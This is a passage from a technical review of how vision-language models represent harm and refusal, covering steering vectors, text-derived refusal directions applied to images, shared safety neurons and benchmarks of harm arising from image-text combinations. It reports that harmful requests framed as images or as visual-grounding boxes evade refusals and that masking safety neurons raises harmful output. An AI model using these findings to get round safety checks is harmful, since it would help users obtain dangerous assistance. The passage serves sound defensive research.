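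But in a further test, adding vectors as long as the steering vectors changed the model's next-token scores. The table gives the distance between the scores before and after each change, which would be about zero for a vector with $J v_0 = 0$.

| Trait | Qwen: steering | Qwen: added vector | Llama: steering | Llama: added vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
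| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |

In Qwen, a random vector changed the scores about as much as the steering vector did. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores even more. However, replacement removes one vector and adds another, so it would have $\sqrt 2$ times the effect of an addition if the model were equally sensitive to every direction. Dividing the effect of addition by that of replacement would then give about 0.71. Four of the five ratios for Qwen were between 0.71 and 0.73.

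The trait scores probably stayed similar simply because adding a random vector barely affects the trait. If formality depends on exactly one direction $g$, steering with $v$ changes it by $g^\top v$. A random vector is almost perpendicular to $g$, so adding one leaves formality almost unchanged, however much it changes the rest of the text. The test would therefore give the same result in a model with only one formality direction, so it doesn't show that several directions represent the trait. It does show that much of a steering vector can be irrelevant to the trait.

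Venkatesh and Kurapath compared two sentiment vectors for Llama. One was the average difference in activations between contrasting prompts, and the other was the direction along which the activations varied most. The vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54, but their effects on sentiment differed by a Cohen's $d$ of only 0.19. If effects add up linearly, either both vectors had little effect, or the part of the second vector perpendicular to the first raised sentiment 1.8 times as much as an equally long step along the first. Weak steering seems more likely, although Venkatesh and Kurapath report that their vectors generally shifted behaviour as intended. Some of their other comparisons also showed clear differences, with a Cohen's $d$ of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on familiar types of prompt.

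A weaker version of their claim is still plausible. $J$ may have many directions that barely affect the output, and measuring its singular values directly would show how many. Extra assumptions, such as those Joshi and colleagues make about how concepts change within pairs, could then help choose among vectors with similar effects.

This ambiguity would not undermine the separation of harmfulness from refusal. If the two directions differed only by a vector with $J v_0 = 0$, steering along them would produce the same output, but in the reply inversion task one produces "Certainly" and the other "No". The cosine of 0.1 between them is less reliable, because adding vectors with no effect on the output could raise or lower it. Venkatesh and Kurapath did not test harmfulness, so it is still unknown how much a harmfulness direction can change before it stops affecting the model's answer.

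## Carrying safety directions and neurons from text to images, video and audio

If a VLM represents harm as one factor, a direction estimated from sentences should also work on photographs, and perhaps on video and speech. Several groups have tried to transfer safety directions and neurons from text to other modalities, mainly because harmful text is much easier to collect than harmful images. Their results also bear on whether harm is a separate factor, but a direction taken from text can improve a model's refusals even if the model has no shared representation of harm across modalities.

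### Replacing a photo with its caption

VLMs often answer harmful requests that they would refuse in writing if the harmful part is in an image. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, looked for the cause by comparing each input with a text-only version in which a caption replaces the image. The VLM writes the caption itself after reading the request, so it tends to describe whatever the request is about. The difference between the two activations is the modality shift:

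$$m = h_{\text{image}} - h_{\text{caption}}.$$

Zou and colleagues took 160 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench and 160 harmless ones from LLaVA-Instruct-80k, a dataset for training VLMs to follow instructions about pictures. Each request came with a picture, an image of written words, and an image combining the two. They trained linear probes on the last token's activation in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. The results in the middle layers were roughly as follows.

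| Probe trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Captions | Captions | 90% |
| Images | Images | 65% |
| Captions | Images | 60% |

In the last row, the caption-trained probe labelled about 95% of the harmless image inputs safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones. The image inputs as a group had moved to the safe side of the boundary the probe learned from text.

The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so the 90% may partly reflect differences in style. The 65% is also a poor measure of how much information about harmfulness the image activations contain, because the probe had only 768 training examples, in groups of three that shared a request, while a LLaVA-1.5-7B activation has 4,096 entries. Jiang and colleagues' HiddenDetect method separated MM-SafetyBench attacks from ordinary image questions almost perfectly in the related LLaVA-1.6-7B.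 Their test used different harmless questions, but a probe with more training data might well do better on LLaVA-1.5 too.

To measure the shift more directly, Zou and colleagues computed a safety direction $s$, the average activation for harmless captioned inputs minus the average for harmful ones. The average modality shift had a cosine above 0.7 with $s$ for harmful image inputs that the model answered, and below 0.2 for those it refused. This difference is less informative than it looks because $s$, like other contrasts between harmful and harmless text, includes a refusal component, so sorting inputs by whether the model refused them tends to produce a difference along $s$. Adding a blank image to harmful text also moved activations towards "safe", which is better evidence and suggests that at least part of the shift doesn't depend on what the image shows.

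### The correction copies the caption's score

Zou and colleagues' method, ShiftDC, splits the modality shift into a part along $s$ and a remainder, then removes the part along $s$:

$$\hat h = h_{\text{image}} - \frac{m^\top s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s.$$

Multiplying both sides by $s^\top$ shows what this does to the safety score:

$$s^\top \hat h = s^\top h_{\text{image}} - s^\top m = s^\top h_{\text{image}} - s^\top\big(h_{\text{image}} - h_{\text{caption}}\big) = s^\top h_{\text{caption}}.$$

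The correction replaces the image version's safety score with the captioned version's and leaves everything perpendicular to $s$ unchanged.

Suppose the first entry of an activation is the safety score, which is negative for harmful inputs, and the photo of a cliff edge with the question about running gives $(2, 5)$. If the caption mentions the cliff edge and the captioned version gives $(-3, 1)$, the corrected activation is $(-3, 5)$. If the caption says only "a scenic coastal path" and the captioned version gives $(2, 1)$, the corrected activation is still $(2, 5)$, which doesn't mark the input as harmful.

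When ShiftDC works, it shows that the caption conveys the harm and that the language model represents it as harmful in text, but not that harm was separable in the image activation, because the method discards that activation's safety score. The model must have extracted the harmful content from the image to describe it, but it could have done so without representing it as harmful.

The results on five VLMs fit this account. For images of written words, the table gives the share of harmful MM-SafetyBench requests that the models answered without a standard refusal phrase. In the "Caption only" column, the caption replaces the image.

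| Model | Image | Caption only | ShiftDC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69.3% | 43.0% | 39.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.5% | 35.2% | 32.1% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 72.0% | 45.3% | 43.3% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 69.0% | 45.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 74.4% | 49.0% | 45.4% |

Captions alone provided 85 to 93% of the improvement, but ShiftDC has the advantage of preserving visual detail. On MM-Vet, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 30.5 without a defence, 30.4 with ShiftDC and 25.4 with captions only.

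The remaining rates of around 40% are averages over categories with very different results. ShiftDC reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate from 70.3% to 6.4% for requests about illegal activity, but only from 100% to 98% for financial advice. The model also answered 97% of the financial questions when they came as text, so copying a score from text couldn't help much.

When Zou and colleagues asked the models directly whether requests were harmful, ShiftDC raised the models' accuracy on image inputs to about the same level as on text. The safety score therefore seems to influence the models' stated judgements as well as their refusals. However, the harmful and harmless requests in this test again came from different datasets.

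### Text-derived refusal directions on images and video

D'Incà and colleagues apply their text-derived refusal direction to images without using captions. In their main test, they ask VLMs to caption safe and unsafe pictures from the ViSU dataset. The request is the same for every picture, so any difference in refusals must come from the pictures. This is a cleaner comparison than the one between MM-SafetyBench and LLaVA-Instruct. But describing a violent picture is not necessarily harmful, so the test concerns unsafe content more than harmful requests.

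D'Incà and colleagues first amplified each activation's existing component along the refusal direction. At most layers, this steering led the models to refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones, but they also refused many safe images. Gemma 3 4B, the model in which safe and unsafe images both align strongly with the refusal direction, refused 96.4% of safe images when the researchers steered layer 10.

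Their solution, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), estimates what all images have in common from pictures that contain only random colours. It subtracts the average activation $\mu$ for these pictures from each new activation, a step called centring, and computes the projection onto the refusal direction $\hat d$ (scaled to length one):

$$p = (h - \mu)^\top \hat d.$$

If $p$ is zero or negative, MARS leaves the activation alone. If $p$ is positive, the method computes

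$$\bar h = h + \alpha\,p\,\hat d, \qquad \alpha = \frac{r}{p},$$

where $r$ is the distance from the centred activation to the nearer of the two text averages, one for refused and one for accepted requests. The $p$ cancels, so the push always has length $r$. In effect, MARS is a linear probe with a threshold at zero, followed by a push towards refusal for every input above the threshold.

| Model | Safe pictures refused | Unsafe pictures refused |
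| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% → 1.3% | 18.2% → 43.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% → 7.3% | 0.2% → 68.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5% → 10.3% | 11.2% → 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% → 2.2% | 14.2% → 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% → 0.6% | 22.9% → 51.1% |

These results are impressive for a direction computed without any images, and they are good evidence that text and images share something related to safety. But unsafe content could have different directions in text and images. If the cosine between them were 0.49, the average that Lee and colleagues found for everyday objects, the text direction would still pick up about half of the image signal.

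MARS also made models refuse more often on Video-SafetyBench, which pairs unsafe videos with harmless-sounding requests. The refusal rate rose from 28.8% to 88.2% for Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% for InternVL 3.5. This is weaker evidence of transfer because the test has no comparable refusal rate for safe videos. If videos tended to fall above the threshold whether or not they were unsafe, refusals would rise just as much.

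### Centring moves the threshold

D'Incà and colleagues describe centring as a way to disentangle safety from modality. But for the projection that MARS uses, it only subtracts a constant:

$$(h - \mu)^\top \hat d = h^\top \hat d - \mu^\top \hat d.$$

The last term is the same for every picture, so centring can't change which of two pictures has the higher projection, and the AUROC stays the same. If unsafe pictures project further towards refusal than safe ones after centring, they also did before centring.

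Centring changes which pictures fall above zero, and this matters a great deal for MARS. It cut Molmo2's refusals from 99.2% to 7.3% of safe pictures and from 97.1% to 68.1% of unsafe ones. Eight coloured pictures worked almost as well as 128, which makes sense if they mainly serve to estimate one number. Centring also affects the length of the push $r$, so it does slightly more than move the threshold, but it doesn't make the direction any better at ranking pictures.

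The separation score that D'Incà and colleagues report seems to suggest otherwise. It is the average cosine between unsafe pictures' activations and the refusal direction, minus the same average for safe pictures:

$$\text{Sep} = \mathbb E_{\text{unsafe}}\big[\cos(h, \hat d)\big] - \mathbb E_{\text{safe}}\big[\cos(h, \hat d)\big].$$

This score was close to zero before centring and rose afterwards in all three models examined. But a cosine is a projection divided by the activation's length, and centring changes some lengths more than others. In the following example, the refusal direction is $(1, 0)$ and the average for coloured pictures is $(10, 5)$.

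| Picture | Activation | Projection | Cosine | Centred activation | Projection | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe | (12, 9) | 12 | 0.80 | (2, 4) | 2 | 0.45 |
| Safe | (9, 5) | 9 | 0.87 | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1.00 |

The separation score rises from −0.07 to 1.45 and the cosines change order, but the unsafe picture's projection is 3 higher than the safe picture's both before and after. An AUROC for the original projections would show more clearly how well the text direction separates the pictures.

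A single constant may also not suit every kind of image. MARS lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU's exam questions from 50.8% to 38.2%, although the model refused only 0.6% of the safe ViSU pictures. MARS only changes activations that reach the threshold, so the activations for many of these harmless questions must have been above it. Pictures of random colours may be a poor baseline for the diagrams and charts that often come with exam questions.

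### Towards "safe" or towards "refuse"?

The two studies appear to contradict each other, though their experiments differ in several ways. Zou and colleagues found that images move activations towards "safe", whereas D'Incà and colleagues found that image activations point towards refusal whether or not the image is safe.

| | Zou and colleagues | D'Incà and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4-7B | newer models, most clearly Gemma 3 4B |
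| Direction | harmful versus harmless captioned inputs | refused versus accepted text requests |
| Image inputs | varied requests, many with words in the image | one request to caption each picture |
| Measure | side of a text-trained boundary; direction of the shift | projection and cosine |
| Baseline | a captioned version of the same input | the zero vector |

The difference in baselines alone could produce the disagreement. Suppose that along a refusal axis, harmless text averages 8, harmful text averages 14 and a harmful image input scores 9. The image input is 5 units closer to "safe" than harmful text is, but measured from zero it points strongly towards refusal. Both descriptions are correct, but it is more useful to know that the image input lies close to harmless text.

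*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a scale on which harmless text prompts average 0 and harmful ones average 1. On this scale, harmful requests to locate something in a picture averaged 0.23 and harmless ones 0.15 in Qwen3-VL-8B, which D'Incà and colleagues also tested. In VisionReasoner-7B, the averages were 0.08 and 0.04.

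All of these positions are much closer to harmless text than to harmful text, as Zou and colleagues' account predicts. They don't contradict D'Incà and colleagues' results, because those were measured from zero. We still can't be certain that images cause the low scores, because the harmful text prompts came from AdvBench, where the requests are blatant, and subtler requests might score low even as text. Differences between the models and directions may also contribute to the disagreement, so the best test would apply both measures to the same captioned and uncaptioned inputs in one model.

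### Asking for a location instead of an answer

An input's position on the refusal axis also depends on what the user asks the model to produce. Shayegani and colleagues built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. The two requests in each pair share the same image, question and intent, but one asks for an answer in words and the other asks the model to mark a point or draw a box on the image, a task called visual grounding. For example, a user asks which object to put on a moving conveyor belt so that it injures someone nearby, and the model answers with a box that a robot could act on directly.

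The five models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, refused far less often when the request was for a location.

| Type of harm | Refused when answering in words | Refused when locating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct harm | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| Social bias | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| Dangerous physical situations | 43.8% | 12.7% |

The activations in Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B showed the same pattern, in that harmful locating requests were closer to the average for harmless text than the matching questions were. Both versions are equally harmful, so an axis that measured only harmfulness should have given them similar scores.

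The axis may instead measure how likely the model is to refuse. VisionReasoner's written reasoning supports this for social bias. The reasoning contained arguments for refusal on 64.5% of the locating requests, but the final answer marked a target in over 99% of cases. It contained such arguments in only 12.5% of cases for direct harm and 3.0% for dangerous situations, so the model may not have recognised the harm in those two categories.

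Fine-tuning experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B also show that refusal can transfer poorly between types of output. When the safety examples contained only text answers, refusals of directly harmful questions rose from 78.0% to 86.5%, but refusals of the matching locating requests fell from 9.7% to 1.8%. Training on locating examples raised both rates, to 95.6% and 94.2%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the first training set had 20 refusals and the second had 100. But 20 were enough to increase refusals of the direct questions, so quantity alone doesn't explain why refusals of locating requests fell.

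When training included both kinds of safety example, the average position of harmful locating requests rose from 0.23 to 0.56 and that of harmless ones rose from 0.15 to 0.25, so the gap grew from 0.08 to 0.31. Training can therefore create much of the separation that a later probe would detect.

### The text-image axis does useful work

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be cautious about removing the difference between text and images from activations, even if modality interferes with measuring harm. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, they computed the direction from the average visual representation to the average text representation, then removed each activation's component along it while models solved problems that contained no images.

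Removing one direction from Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images in one vocabulary, lowered its accuracy at following navigation instructions on a grid described in words by 27.6 percentage points and raised its accuracy on Boolean logic by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a matched text-only model, lowered navigation accuracy by 2 points, so Chameleon's reliance on this direction seems to come from its multimodal training.

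Many dangers depend on spatial relations, such as how close a running path is to a cliff edge, and removing the text-image axis could damage the model's ability to judge these relations. This is only a possibility, as Zhang and colleagues did not test safety. ShiftDC and MARS mostly avoid the risk. ShiftDC removes only the part of the modality shift that lies along the safety direction, and MARS uses the centred activation to choose its push but adds the push to the original activation.

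The effect also varied among models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the axis barely affected the navigation task but impaired a task about coloured objects. In BAGEL, which can both understand and generate images, a probe could read spatial information along the axis for image understanding, but removing that axis did not selectively impair spatial reasoning, so this seems to be another direction that a probe can read but the model doesn't use.

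### Neurons shared by text, images and audio

Other researchers look for individual neurons instead of directions. A neuron here is one entry in the hidden layer of the small network that processes each token separately. In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons that support refusals in text, images and audio. They gave models 472 harmful requests as text, text with an image, and text with audio. For each form, they listed the 3% of neurons in each layer with the most influence on the layer's output, then removed any that were equally prominent for harmless requests. They counted the neurons left on all three lists as shared.

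Yu and colleagues tested whether these neurons matter by masking them (suppressing their activity) and comparing the result with masking the same number of random neurons in each layer. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a harmful response.

| Model | Benchmark | Unchanged | Random neurons masked | Shared neurons masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Omni-SafetyBench | 29.1% | 30.4% | 45.2% |
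| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Lingua-SafetyBench | 29.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% |
| VITA-1.5 | Omni-SafetyBench | 27.7% | 28.3% | 46.5% |
| VITA-1.5 | Lingua-SafetyBench | 33.7% | 34.5% | 50.5% |

Accuracy on OmniBench, a test of general ability with text, images and audio, changed by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, so the shared neurons affect safety fairly selectively.

The shared neurons also account for most of the effect of the longer image list. Masking every neuron on that list raised Qwen's rate on Lingua-SafetyBench by 29.4 points, and masking only the shared neurons raised it by 22.4. For VITA, the increases were 17.7 and 16.8 points. It would be useful to mask only the neurons that are on the text list but not the image list, to see whether safety on images stays intact.

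Strengthening the shared neurons had the opposite effect. When Yu and colleagues tripled the neurons' activity, Qwen's rate of harmful responses fell from 23.2% to 8.0% on requests with audio and from 30.6% to 13.9% on Video-SafetyBench, although the researchers had used no video to find the neurons. Refusals of harmless text prompts with alarming words rose only slightly, from 41.3% to 42.0%. That figure would have risen more if Qwen had become less willing to answer in general, so the neurons seem to respond to more than alarming words.

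In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for ten languages, with one set of requests where the harm came mainly from the image and another where it came mainly from the text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking the safety neurons raised harmful responses from 30.7% to 51.2% on the image set and from 19.6% to 58.4% on the text set. Masking random neurons instead gave 26.1% and 20.7%. Shi and colleagues describe the overlap between the safety neurons for different languages and modalities as "moderate".

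### How much overlap would chance produce?

Consider a layer with 10,000 neurons. Each list contains at most 3% of them, or 300. If two lists had nothing to do with each other, they would share about

$$10{,}000 \times 0.03^2 = 9$$

neurons, or 3% of each list. Three unrelated lists would share $10{,}000 \times 0.03^3 = 0.27$ neurons, which is about one neuron in every four layers. An overlap of 30% between two lists would therefore be ten times the chance level. The shared set in SafeNexus is also very likely to exceed chance, given how much masking it changes the models' behaviour.

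But this is a weak test, because the lists could overlap for other reasons. Both teams' rankings depend partly on the size of a neuron's output weights, which are the same for every input, so a neuron with large weights can rank highly in every modality. Excluding neurons that are prominent for harmless requests removes many of these, but some will remain because they fall just inside the top 3% for harmful requests and just outside it for harmless ones.

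Yu and colleagues also used the same 472 requests in all three forms. If many of these requests concern fraud, neurons that represent money could appear on every list. Testing on 500 separate requests shows that the neurons matter beyond the original examples, but those requests may cover the same topics. The overlap between languages in Shi and colleagues' study is harder to attribute to particular words, though it could still come from shared topics or images.

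A more serious problem is that Yu and colleagues added the same instruction to every harmful request when searching for neurons. It described the request as harmful and told the model to refuse, while the harmless requests had no such instruction. Neurons that respond to the instruction could therefore appear on all three lists even if the image and audio had no effect on the model. They explain that they wanted neurons that take part in the safety response, rather than ones that merely encode harmful content. That choice is reasonable for improving refusals, but it makes the overlap between the lists poor evidence of a shared representation of harm.

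A shared refusal mechanism could explain most of these findings, even in a model with no single harm factor. Such a model might have one detector for harmful text and an unrelated one for harmful images, both of which activate the same refusal neurons. Those neurons would appear on every list, and masking them would increase harmful responses in every modality. Strengthening them would make the model safer on both text and images.

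Asking the masked model whether a request could cause harm would help to distinguish these possibilities. If it still recognised harmful photos and sentences but no longer refused them, the shared neurons would be refusal neurons. If it could no longer recognise harm in either but still described the photos correctly, the case for a shared harm factor would be much stronger. The neuron search could also use different requests in each modality and no added instruction, which would make any remaining overlap harder to attribute to how the lists were made.

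## Harm that arises only when image and text are combined

A photo of railway tracks in a green landscape is harmless, and so is a message from someone who feels tired and wants to lie down somewhere beautiful, but together they call for an urgent warning. A direction for dangerous content won't necessarily activate on this input, because neither the photo nor the message contains any. The contrastive theorems don't cover this case either, since they concern what an image and its text share. If a VLM represents this kind of harm, its language model must have computed it by combining the two parts.

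### A two-by-two design

Researchers can isolate the effect of combining by replacing each part with a neutral one. For the runner at the cliff, this gives four activations:

| | "What time of day is it here?" | "How should I practise running here?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photo of a walkway | $h_{00}$ | $h_{01}$ |
| Photo of a cliff edge | $h_{10}$ | $h_{11}$ |

The interaction is the activation with both parts, minus each part alone, plus neither:

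$$I = h_{11} - h_{10} - h_{01} + h_{00}.$$

If the cliff always adds the same vector $\tau$ and the running question always adds the same vector $\rho$, the terms cancel and $I$ is zero. A non-zero $I$ means the activation depends on the combination of the two.

That dependence need not involve harm. Matching a question to its photo can produce an interaction whatever the topic, as can rescaling every activation to the same length. Researchers therefore need to compare the interaction for harmful combinations with the interaction for harmless ones. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) studies harm that arises when several harmless images appear together. It includes harmless combinations to detect models that classify any set of images as dangerous.

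The image and the text must also each be harmless alone, and many older tests fail this condition. *VLSBench* (2024) reports that simple fine-tuning on text was enough for VLMs to do well on several multimodal safety benchmarks, so the wording of the requests must have revealed the harm.

### When harm needs both parts

In the earlier cliff example, harm requires both a cliff ($c = 1$) and a plan to run ($r = 1$). A linear probe with the score $c + r - 1.5$ can detect this harm even if the model has stored only these two features.

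The probe's direction, $(1, 1)$, is a poor candidate for a harm factor, though. A cliff alone raises the score from −1.5 to −0.5, and so does running alone. If the first feature can vary in strength, a strong cliff feature ($c = 2$) paired with a question about geology scores 0.5, the same as the dangerous request. Steering along the direction would add both a cliff and a plan to run. So in this case a single direction can classify requests correctly without being separate from content.

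Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, applied the two-by-two design to the 167 items of SIUO, a benchmark whose name stands for "Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output". They used two VLMs that they had trained to refuse harmful combinations. For each item they had one harmful combination, two versions with only the original image, two with only the original request, and one with neither. The difference in means between the harmful combination and the other five is then

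$$\xi + \tfrac35(\tau + \rho),$$

where $\xi$ is the interaction. Three fifths of each part's separate effect remains in the direction.

On held-out items, this direction had an AUROC of 0.83 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and a logistic probe had one of 1.00. Lee and colleagues point out that no probe could achieve this from the image alone or the text alone, since every comparison input shares something with the harmful one. But a probe could achieve it by adding the two. Even if $\xi$ were zero, the score along $\tau + \rho$ would be highest when both parts were present. The perfect AUROC therefore doesn't show that the model computed the combined harm. The average interaction would be a better direction to test, because the separate effects cancel in it. Lee and colleagues define it but give no detection score for it.

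### When harm depends on a mismatch

Suppose a photo shows a patient's wristband with blood type A or B, and a nurse asks the model to confirm a transfusion of type A or B. Each transfusion is safe for a patient with the same blood type and dangerous for a patient with the other. Let $x = 1$ if the wristband shows B and $y = 1$ if the request is for B, and let each be 0 otherwise. The request is harmful when exactly one of $x$ and $y$ is 1, a relation called exclusive or.

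No weighted sum $s = w_1x + w_2y + b$ can detect this. For the two harmful cases to score above zero, we need

$$w_1 + b > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad w_2 + b > 0,$$

so $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$ must be positive. For the two safe cases to score below zero, we need

$$b < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad w_1 + w_2 + b < 0,$$

so the same sum must be negative.

A linear probe can succeed here only if the model has already combined the image and text into a feature such as $m$, which is 1 for a mismatch. Success would be much better evidence than in the cliff case, where the probe can do the combining itself. The design also balances the content, since half of the harmful cases and half of the safe ones show a B wristband. A difference in means therefore contains $m$ but neither $x$ nor $y$.

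The remaining alternative explanation is that a direction responds to any mismatch between image and text, including harmless ones such as a caption that calls a dog a cat. A direction that responded to the transfusion error and the railway tracks, but not to the mislabeled dog, would be a strong candidate for a separate harm factor.

### Hateful Memes and SIUO

In 2020, Kiela and colleagues released Hateful Memes, a dataset of 10,000 memes, some of which have the same words but different images. In one pair, the caption praises "a truck that comes with a dishwasher". The caption is a joke about appliances with one image and an insult to a woman with the other.

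Six years later, the dataset is still difficult. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, tested seven VLMs using macro-F1. This score gives the harmful and harmless classes equal weight, and random guessing scores about 50. GPT-5.5 scored 71.7 without training on the task, and the open models scored between 45.8 and 63.1. Some memes depend on old television programmes or political figures, so a low score can also reflect a lack of background knowledge.

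SIUO asks for safe answers instead of labels. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, report the share of unsafe answers from several open models:

| Model | Unsafe answers on SIUO |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 54.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.1% |

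The larger model did better in the Gemma family and worse in the Qwen family, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

### MuPHI

Saha and colleagues built a benchmark, MuPHI, to remove the need for outside knowledge. They started with 1,400 pairs from an earlier dataset, each made up of an image description and a caption that were harmless on their own. They discarded descriptions that were too abstract to draw, generated images from the rest, and printed the captions on them. They made the harmless versions by printing a different phrase on the same image. After two annotators reviewed every candidate, 659 harmful and 971 harmless examples remained, covering hate speech, physical harm, pornography and fraud.

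In one example, banknotes come out of a small machine above the words "look like a million bucks". The combination suggests counterfeiting. One VLM described the notes and explained the idiom correctly, but called the meme benign.

The researchers tested each model with a direct question and with a prompt that made it describe the image and the text separately before judging them together.

| Macro-F1 on MuPHI | Direct question | Separate descriptions first |
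| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.6 | 75.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.9 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 77.7 |

Another language model then compared the open models' explanations with explanations that people had checked. At least 87.5% of explanations identified the image and the text well. Fewer identified why the combination was harmful or harmless, from 52.1% for one Qwen model to 76.0% for InternVL3. Saha and colleagues conclude that the models perceive each part but fail to connect them.

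The banknote example fits this conclusion, but the open models' low scores came mainly from false alarms. With the direct question, these models caught 87.5 to 97.8% of the harmful memes but correctly cleared only 15 to 48% of the harmless ones. The prompt may have encouraged false alarms, because it asked the model to explain "the exact cross-modal harm mechanism" before any harm had been established. A false alarm also counts as a wrong explanation, so it lowers the score for connecting the parts. GPT-5.5, in contrast, cleared 89.6% of the harmless memes but missed about a quarter of the harmful ones.

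A more direct test is to change only the image or the text and see whether the model's verdict changes. Saha and colleagues used 457 pairs of MuPHI memes with the same image and different text, and 1,050 pairs from Hateful Memes with the same text and different images. In almost every setting, the models changed their verdict in fewer than half of the pairs. They judged both memes correctly in at most 35% of the MuPHI pairs and 25% of the Hateful Memes pairs. Random guessing would change the verdict in 50% of pairs and judge both memes correctly in 25%.

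Neither set of pairs fills all four cells of the two-by-two design. MuPHI never puts the harmful caption on a neutral image, so an interaction can't be calculated from its pairs. The harmless phrases are also deliberately positive, or condemn whatever the image shows. A model could learn to recognise this tone from the text alone, and a text-only classifier would show how well the tone distinguishes harmless pairs from harmful ones.

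### Training models to explain the combination

Models trained on labeled examples do well on the dataset they were trained on but poorly on others. After such training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 91.6 on MuPHI but averaged 59.6 on three other meme datasets. If it had learned a general concept of harm that arises from combining image and text, its score should have dropped much less.

Saha and colleagues therefore added a second stage, Compositional Harm Interpretation Learning (CHIL). The model writes eight explanations for each meme, and reinforcement learning favours those with the highest reward:

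$$R = R_{\text{out}} + 0.4\,c\,R_{\text{res}}.$$

$R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. $R_{\text{res}}$ is a score from 0 to 1 that a small language model gives the explanation without access to the image. The score reflects whether the explanation links a specific visual detail to specific words, relies on evidence it has stated, and supports its own verdict. The factor $c$ is 1 for correct verdicts and 0.25 for wrong ones, so the reward for a wrong verdict is at most −0.9.

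The researchers trained three VLMs on each of four datasets and tested how well they transferred to the other three. With training datasets other than Hateful Memes, CHIL improved all 27 transfer results, by 2.5 points on average. Training on Hateful Memes improved scores on that dataset by 8.9 points but worsened seven of nine transfer results, possibly because the dataset's labels are inconsistent.

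These gains are real but small, and rewarding good explanations doesn't seem to have caused them. With MuPHI as the training data, reinforcement learning with $R_{\text{out}}$ transferred about as well with or without $R_{\text{res}}$. Adding $R_{\text{res}}$ improved the explanations, but changed the average score on other datasets by −1.1, 0.1 and −1.5 points for the three models.

CHIL also raised the share of pairs with two correct verdicts, by up to 3.8 points on MuPHI and 5.4 on Hateful Memes. For Qwen2.5-VL on MuPHI, the share rose from 21.3% to 25.1%. Such a low share is hard to reconcile with the same model's macro-F1 of 96.9 after training on MuPHI, which implies about three errors in 96 memes and therefore at most three pairs with a wrong verdict. The two figures must come from different pairs or different versions of the model, so the flip rates are weak evidence of what the best-trained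 model can do.

### A separate direction for each pair

When harm depends on a combination of factors, the change that increases it depends on the starting point. In the earlier example of harm as danger times vigour, running faster increases harm only where there is danger. A detector that reads only danger and vigour separately may therefore need different directions in different situations. If the model has computed their product and stored it along its own direction, the detector needs only that direction.

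*Counterfactual Neighborhood Risk Fields* (CNRF) describes a detector that can use local directions. For each matched pair, with a harmless activation $b_i$ and a harmful one $q_i$, it computes a midpoint and a direction:

$$m_i = \tfrac12(b_i + q_i), \qquad a_i = q_i - b_i.$$

A new input $z$ then gets the score

$$c_i(z) = \frac{2\,(z - m_i)^\top a_i}{\lVert a_i\rVert^2},$$

which is −1 at the harmless end of the pair and 1 at the harmful end. The method combines the directions of the pairs whose midpoints lie nearest to the input, 16 pairs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 4 for InternVL3-8B. When the score is high enough, the VLM reviews its own answer before releasing it.

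Across five families of image-based attack, the average share of attacks that failed rose from 56 to 89% for Qwen and from 70 to 89% for InternVL. The models also answered fewer harmless requests that merely looked risky, down from 72 to 59% for Qwen and from 77 to 70% for InternVL. The third model, Gemma 3 12B, improved too, but its detector compares the model's internal scores for words associated with harm and safety instead of using local directions.

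To test whether local directions are necessary, the researchers replaced them with one direction combined from all the pairs. They also repeated the test on a fairer subset of 430 inputs, which left out presentation formats that contained only one of the two labels.

| AUROC | Local directions | One global direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, all 770 inputs | 94.1 | 93.3 |
| Qwen, fairer subset | 94.6 | 94.0 |
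| InternVL, all 770 inputs | 87.2 | 76.8 |
| InternVL, fairer subset | 86.6 | 91.5 |

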